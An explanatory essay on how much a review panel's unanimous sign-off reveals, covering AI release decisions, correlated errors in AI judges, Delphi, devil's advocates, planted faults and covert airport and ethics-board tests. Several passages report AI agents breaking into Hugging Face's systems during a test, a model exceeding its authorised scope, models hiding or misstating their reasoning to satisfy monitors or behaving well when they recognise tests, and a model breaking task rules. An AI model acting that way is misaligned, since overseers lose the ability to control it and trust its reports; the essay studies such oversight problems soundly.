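It is unclear how good the testers' instincts were. OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, and judging their instincts would also require knowing how often testers said the same about harmless updates. OpenAI still promised to block future launches because of such impressions, even if the measurements looked good.

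### Releases that OpenAI delayed or refused

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. The following month, OpenAI shelved the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

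The second decision shows that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a finished product, at a considerable cost to the company. It is weaker evidence of how strict those checks usually are. An organisation that approved nine releases in ten automatically, and refused half of those it examined, would still refuse one release in 20. An observer who followed 14 of its decisions would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one refusal.

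The refusal in September 2026 followed an incident in July when, during a test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that the incident had started a wider change in thinking at AI companies and that researchers were seriously concerned (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The refusal is therefore evidence about OpenAI's caution after the incident, but weak evidence about the approvals a year earlier.

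OpenAI's decision to shelve the model doesn't reveal how the reviewers voted. Executives could have shelved it against the advice of reviewers who approved it, or after the reviewers unanimously recommended stopping.

### Doubts that staff took to a journalist

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who disagreed with each other. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies.

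Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

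The article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists. It cannot show how common the disagreement is, because the journalist's sources were not a random sample and people with doubts have more reason to talk. In a workforce of 5,000, two dozen people would be about one in 200. Some of the sources may not have worked for either company.

Since the models had not been released, the article also does not show that anyone had signed off on a release they privately thought unsafe. Some of the doubters may have objected internally, and that may be one reason the companies held the models back. If so, the process worked as it should. It would be more worrying if they went to a journalist because they thought objecting internally would have no effect. To distinguish these cases, an outsider would need to know what the employees had told their managers and whether anyone wrote it down.

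Researchers told Mills that the companies' most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, every test it recognises will give the same misleading result. Reviewers could then all approve a dangerous model, even if each read the results separately and felt free to refuse.

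### A signature compared with a written review

Executives make the final decision at both companies, and even fewer people decide when a new Anthropic model appears between Risk Reports. Colleagues comment on the experts' findings, and the Anthropic system card for Mythos Preview says that the Responsible Scaling Officer alone then makes the final determination. Apparent unanimity about a new Claude model may therefore be one person's conclusion after reading other people's comments.

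With so few people deciding, an outsider can learn more from the written comments than from the number of approvals. A signature from METR would have shown only that it agreed, whereas in its full review METR also said which arguments it had rejected, what other evidence it had used, and that it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

Anthropic has published some records of this kind. In 2025, it released a pilot report on sabotage risk with a review by its Alignment Stress Testing team and an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had read both the full and the redacted drafts. For the automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report, however, METR received the internal review privately, so the public could not check whether Anthropic's own reviewers had noticed the problems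 with the survey. Either they noticed and the company went ahead anyway, or they needed outside help to see a weakness in the main piece of evidence.

Publishing a review also has a drawback, because people who know that the public will read their comments may soften them. They may also prepare more carefully, as newer members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee did. If the company instead shares an internal review with an outside body such as METR, reviewers avoid some of this pressure, but the public has to rely on that body's summary.

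### Models that check models

AI developers increasingly use their own models in the tests that reviewers rely on. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems that tested it and analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could have used that work to influence its own assessment. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such goals. But it warned that teams might come to accept code changes they did not fully understand.

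Models can also find real faults. In the same round of tests, a Claude-based check found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules on two parts of the task of speeding up code. Staff had found the same problem in the previous model by reading transcripts. An automated check can read far more transcripts than people can, and embarrassment will not keep it from reporting a problem.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

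Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, supports the same conclusion. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved. A developer that replaces its AI reviewer with a better one may therefore get fewer errors overall but less protection against the errors that remain.

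These papers used test questions with known answers, so their figures do not directly give the chance that two models will both miss a dangerous flaw. Shared errors could still make a sign-off much less informative. Suppose two AI reviewers are each as skilled as a member of the panel of five. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer's approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3. If the second reviewer instead approves half of the flawed releases that the first wrongly approved, and still approves 90 per cent of the sound ones, its approval multiplies the ratio by only 1.8.

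Using a rival developer's model as the second reviewer should help, because the two models won't share mistakes that come from having the same developer. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies are similar, so an outsider should not treat even their agreement as independent. A human who reads the original transcripts may be slower and less consistent than either model but still add more evidence if she makes different mistakes.

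## Procedures that keep judgments independent, and how to test a panel

An organisation can stop reviewers from copying each other by changing when it collects their verdicts and who hears them. It can do less about sources of error that all the reviewers share, such as a test report that misses a defect. A panel may also follow every recommended procedure and still approve whatever reaches it, so an outsider needs a way to test the panel.

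### Written verdicts and voting order

The simplest procedure is for each reviewer to write down her verdict and reasons before any discussion, and for the organisation to keep these records. This stops her from copying a colleague and, as Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests, makes her less likely to give up her own verdict later. It also lets an outsider see whether all the signers had approved before the discussion.

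Simultaneous voting protects only the vote itself from influence. Members of the FDA's committees, for example, still discuss each product before they vote. If reviewers must vote in turn, the most junior can go first. Suppose Ines votes with the four less expert colleagues from the earlier example, each of whom, judging alone, would approve 80 per cent of sound releases and 50 per cent of flawed ones. Four in five releases are sound, and everyone requires odds of at least 5 to 1 that a release is sound before approving it.

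| Order of voting | Likelihood ratio of five approvals | Sound releases that win all five |
|---|---|---|
| Ines first | 4.8 | 72% |
| Ines last | 12 | 46% |
| All at once | 20 | 37% |

If Ines approves first, only the second reviewer might still refuse, and the other three approve whatever they find. If Ines votes last, three of her colleagues rely on their own findings and she can still refuse. But under a veto rule, more informative votes also block more sound releases. If everyone is willing to approve any release that is more likely sound than flawed, the order makes no difference because only Ines's own finding affects the result.

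### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. A coordinator collects anonymous estimates, sends everyone a summary of the answers and often of the reasons for them, and asks for revised estimates. The process repeats for several rounds.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In an experiment they published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was two or three times the lowest. Nobody knew the right answer, so the narrower range does not prove that the experts had come closer to it.

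In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that tested the accuracy of Delphi groups. The groups did better than the average of separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these studies asked students general-knowledge questions, which are a poor substitute for judging the safety of a new product.

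Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a superior, but reviewers who see the median may still move towards it, so only the first-round assessments are independent.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred option. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, that person also proposes an alternative plan. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research, groups using either technique did better than groups relying on uncontested expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not.

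*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned advocates with a person who really held the minority view. It tested three kinds of advocate: one the group knew agreed with her assigned position, one it knew disagreed, and one whose private view it did not know. The sincere dissenter led groups to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. The sincere and assigned dissenters used identical arguments, according to Charlan Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

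An earlier experiment suggests a reason, since people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further arguments for their original view. Nemeth also told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared having a devil's advocate with having none. A panel that cannot find a sincere dissenter probably gains something by appointing a devil's advocate. However, Nemeth and her colleagues measured solutions to a problem, not whether a group noticed a dangerous fault.

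An organisation may find sincere dissenters by reading the first-round verdicts. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. If one reviewer has privately refused to sign off, the panel could ask her to speak first instead of assigning the role of dissenter to someone who has approved.

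An objection from an assigned devil's advocate gives an observer no evidence about the release (its likelihood ratio is 1), because the advocate would have objected to any release. She provides evidence only if she finds a fault, or if she searches hard without finding one and the record shows what she tried.

### Separate panels and recorded dissent

Two panels that do not communicate cannot copy each other. Suppose each panel of five approves automatically 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Unanimous approval by one panel then has a likelihood ratio of about 6.2, and unanimous approval by both has a ratio of about 38. If the same ten reviewers sat on a single panel with the same rate of automatic approval, unanimous approval would have a ratio of only 4.1.

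This gain depends on the two panels having different reasons for automatic approval. If both approve because the chief executive has already announced the launch date, the ratio for ten approvals is 4.1 again. Two panels that read the same misleading report will also make the same mistake. The NeurIPS experiments measured disagreement between separate committees, but they did not test whether a second committee improved decisions.

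Recording minority opinions preserves objections for people who were not at the meeting and lets an organisation check years later whether its dissenters tended to be right. The evidence, which comes more from real institutions than from experiments, is mixed. Dissents in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons did not reach the public intact, and members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee dissented less once they expected publication. An organisation could therefore record dissenters' reasons in full, pass them to everyone who makes the decision, and publish them without names.

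### Janis's remedies

Janis proposed nine ways to prevent groupthink, based partly on how President Kennedy changed his methods between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers have repeatedly tested only two of the nine, impartial leadership and the devil's advocate.

Two other experiments come close to testing further remedies. Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sezgin Cihangir (2001) gave groups a first task that encouraged either critical thinking or agreement, and the critical-thinking groups then did better on a hidden profile task. Norman Maier and Richard Hoffman (1960) asked groups that had solved a problem to solve it again, and the second solutions were generally better.

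| Janis's remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The leader does not state a preference at the start | Several experiments, including Flowers's, found a wider discussion |
| Someone acts as devil's advocate | Better than no challenge, but less effective than a sincere dissenter |
| The leader asks every member to be critical | Indirect support from the experiment on critical thinking |
| The group holds a second meeting to reconsider its decision | Indirect support from the experiment on second solutions |
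| Separate groups study the same question | Little evidence on whether decisions improve |
| The group divides into subgroups, then compares results | Little or no direct testing |
| Members consult trusted colleagues outside the group | Little or no direct testing |
| Outside experts attend and challenge the group | Little or no direct testing |
| The group spends time on rivals' warning signals | Little or no direct testing |

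### The surprisingly popular answer

All these procedures try to keep verdicts from depending on one another. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, instead try to correct for knowledge that voters share. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how everyone else will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

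Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and historically important, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "Yes" wins the vote but gets a smaller share than people predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

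It might seem enough to ask how confident people are and give more weight to those who are sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that this can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their numbers fit an anonymous staff survey about two products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who approve | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who approve | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who refuse | 83% | 83% |
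| Average prediction of the share who approve | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Refuse | Approve |
| Truth | Flawed | Sound |

Products A and B receive identical votes and confidence levels, yet A is flawed and B is sound. Staff approve products like A more readily. For products like A, 95 per cent of staff approve a sound one and 67 per cent approve a flawed one. For products like B, 67 per cent approve a sound one and 17 per cent approve a flawed one. We would therefore expect 67 per cent approval for either a flawed A or a sound B.

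An outsider who does not know these rates can infer whether the product is sound by comparing actual approval with the approval staff predicted. Staff know both rates but not whether the product is sound, so their predictions fall between the two. The product is probably sound if actual approval is higher than predicted and probably flawed if it is lower.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The questions included American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. The art professionals all knew that expensive works are rare and each allowed for it, so the majority vote counted the same knowledge many times. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above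 $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. A panel of reviewers who all know that their company's products are usually safe could make the same mistake.

The method cannot overturn a unanimous vote, because 100 per cent approval is never less than people predicted. It is more useful for private first-round verdicts or a larger anonymous survey, such as the one Anthropic held about Claude Opus 4.6. On a panel of five, one vote changes the result by 20 percentage points, so chance has a large effect. A reviewer who wants a launch could cheat by predicting that few others will approve. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions. If the shared evidence is misleading, the method will give the answer that best fits that evidence, which may be wrong.

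### Planted faults

A planted fault is a defect that someone puts before reviewers, without telling them, to see whether they catch it. Because the organisation knows the release is flawed, it can count how often the panel unanimously approves one that is. It doesn't have to assume that the reviewers are independent, because copying, silence and automatic approval all raise the count, whatever their causes.

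Suppose an organisation plants a fault in each of 20 releases, and the panel unanimously approves none of them. The true rate at which it unanimously approves faulty releases, p, could still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no such approvals in 20 tests is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.14, so the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is about 14 per cent. If the panel unanimously approves 59 per cent of sound releases, the likelihood ratio of its unanimity is at least 0.59 ÷ 0.14, or about 4.

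| Planted faults, with no unanimous approvals | Upper limit on the rate | Likelihood ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 59 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 237 |

If the panel unanimously approves even one of the 20, the upper limit rises to about 22 per cent and the ratio may be as low as 2.7. Few organisations could run enough tests to confirm the ratio of 243 that independence would give. The limits are also less certain if the 59 per cent comes from only a few reviews.

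Planted faults are still much better than ordinary votes at exposing a bad panel. If a panel approves automatically one time in ten, an organisation using 28 planted faults, instead of around 700 ordinary reviews, would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the panel unanimously approve at least one. An independent panel would have only about a 7 per cent chance of unanimously approving any of the 28.

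An organisation that plants an error in a test report learns whether reviewers read the report carefully. To learn whether the tests themselves miss something, it has to plant the fault in a copy of the product. Someone outside the panel must also be ready to stop the release if everyone approves it.

Faults planted to test a panel should also vary in difficulty. In the trial reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, read papers with deliberate mistakes. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and training made only a slight difference later. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five.

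If five independent reviewers each had a 29 per cent chance of catching any given error, which is roughly the average in the first paper, all five would miss it 18 per cent of the time. But suppose half of the errors are easy, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and half are hard, with an 8 per cent chance. The average is still 29 per cent, but all five reviewers now miss an error 35 per cent of the time, mostly because of the hard ones. An organisation that tests its panel by planting only easy errors will therefore overestimate how often the panel catches real ones.

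### A fake medical device and three ethics boards

American researchers need approval from an institutional review board, a panel that checks whether the risks are acceptable, before they test many kinds of drugs and devices on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a device company and sent the same trial plan to three such boards. In the trial, surgeons would use the device inside women's bodies after an operation. Nobody had tested the device, and the company's researcher had a forged medical licence.

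One board, Coast IRB, asked for simpler wording on the consent form and then approved the plan by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". Another board voted unanimously to reject the plan, and one member called it the riskiest he had seen there. The third board also refused to approve it, and an employee called the plan "junk".

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a 2009 hearing, shows how Coast reached its unanimous vote. According to Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, the doctor mainly responsible for the review told his colleagues that the plan looked fine. The board's chair relied on his recommendation and voted to approve without reading the full plan. The doctor had questioned whether the FDA had cleared the substance,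 but he wrote that the answer would not change his recommendation, and nobody checked. Coast normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan.

Seven votes here seem to have added little to one doctor's opinion. The other two boards noticed the danger because they asked for evidence, such as the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. Yet none of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged licence or invented career. Separate panels can miss the same problem if they all accept the same kind of document without checking it.

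The test cannot show how often ethics boards approve dangerous trials. GAO tested only three boards and chose ones whose initial paperwork was relatively light. Even if it had chosen them at random, one approval out of three would fit a true approval rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, complained that GAO had forged documents and used an elaborate deception, in a company press release that Applied Clinical Trials published as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*. He said that Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself and had laid off at least five people, and that he would have preferred a conference of industry leaders to identify what needed fixing. Coast soon announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

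Coast could have rejected the plan without discovering the fraud, as the other two boards did when they judged it unsafe. Dueber's objection to the fraud still had some merit, because a board that trusts its applicants could be good at judging honest plans, and a test with forged papers may not measure that skill. An organisation testing its own panel can avoid much of the harm of such a test by telling reviewers in advance that it will sometimes plant faults, without saying when, and by using the results to improve the process instead of punishing individuals.

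### Covert tests of airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, has a longer record of being tested with planted faults. In 2015, undercover testers got weapons or fake explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

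A passenger gets through only if every stage of the screening clears them, much as a release under a veto rule needs every signature. Even if the checkpoints had let every harmless passenger through, clearance would have been weak evidence that someone was not carrying such an item, with a likelihood ratio of only 70 ÷ 67, or about 1.04. The tests do not measure deterrence, which may be one of the main benefits of screening.

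Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said checkpoints had failed more than half of a new series of tests. Asked if the figure was 80 per cent, the source said that was "in the ballpark", which is too vague to show how much the screening had improved.

The quality of the 2015 tests is also open to question. Zenko points out in *How Not to Red Team* that the official in charge told Congress his testers had no specialised background or training. Skilled attackers might have succeeded even more often, though inexperienced testers may also have been less able to imitate a realistic attack.

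Airport screeners sometimes know when they are being tested. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests that airport staff ran on their own colleagues with the same tests run by outsiders from headquarters. In checkpoint searches, screeners had higher detection rates on the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff could often recognise the bag because the testers used the same one every time. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, so some were easier to find than others.

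TSA's inspection office took more care to keep its tests a surprise. It warned an airport's security director only immediately before testing, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly. A release panel would be harder to surprise, since its members know each other and review far fewer cases. An outside body should therefore choose and plant the faults, using a new kind each time.

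Frequent testing can also distort the result. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting many faults may therefore make reviewers better at finding real ones, but a panel tested in a short burst will probably look more vigilant than it normally is.

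Finding a weakness through testing does not ensure that anyone fixes it. Starting in 2015, TSA inspectors referred nine weaknesses they had found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, that process had not formally resolved any of the nine, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO (2019) reported in June that TSA had carried out or was working on GAO's recommendations.

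### What else an observer can ask for

Most outsiders cannot plant faults themselves, but a regulator, a customer or an auditor can ask whether anyone has done so and what happened. They can also ask for other records:

- **The first-round verdicts.** These reveal how many reviewers approved before they heard their colleagues. If a panel's first round is unanimous even on hard cases, the reviewers may share a source, or may be approving automatically.
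- **Who changed their verdict, and after what contact.** A reviewer who withdrew her refusal because a new test addressed the fault has more evidence than before. If she withdrew it after a conversation with the head of the project, the observer needs to know what was said. The record should also include follow-up conversations with people who approved, which METR found missing from Anthropic's survey.
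- **Past refusals, delays and requests for changes.** A panel that never stops anything may be reviewing only good cases, or may not be reviewing them properly.
- **Which tests each signer ran, and which reports she read in full.** At Coast, this question would have shown that the chair had voted without reading the whole plan.
- **What dissent has cost.** An observer can ask what happened to the last few people who objected, whether they kept their roles and whether anyone checked if they were right.

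A long record of approvals can set an upper limit on how informative a panel's approval is. Coast had approved all 356 plans it reviewed in five years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*, although a news report on the hearing said it had rejected one. Suppose 18 of the plans, about 5 per cent, were unsafe. A board that rejected at most one plan must have approved at least 17 of them, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of no more than 18 ÷ 17, or about 1.06. This calculation would understate the value of approval from a board that made unsafe plans safe by demanding changes first, so an observer should also ask what changes the board demanded.

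### When the procedures cost too much

Structured disagreement takes time. In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that groups using a devil's advocate examined their assumptions better than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to produce a plan (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Separate panels need more experts, and a company may not have ten people who understand the product. Delay can also cause harm by keeping a useful drug from patients or a security update from users.

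Organisations can fake these procedures, just as they can arrange a token refusal. For example, reviewers can agree on their verdicts by telephone before writing them down separately. An observer should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a fault that a reviewer found and the team then had to fix.

For easy cases, the extra checks may do more harm than good. If 800 of every 1,000 releases are sound, then at the usual error rates a panel of five independent reviewers who each have a veto stops about 60 more flawed releases than a single reviewer would, but also holds back about 248 more sound ones. Holding back roughly four sound releases for each extra flawed one stopped may be worthwhile if a flaw could kill someone. If 999 of every 1,000 releases are sound, as with minor updates to a familiar product, the panel holds back about 1,000 more sound releases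 for each extra flawed one it stops. In that case, a single careful reviewer and an easy way to withdraw the update would usually be better.
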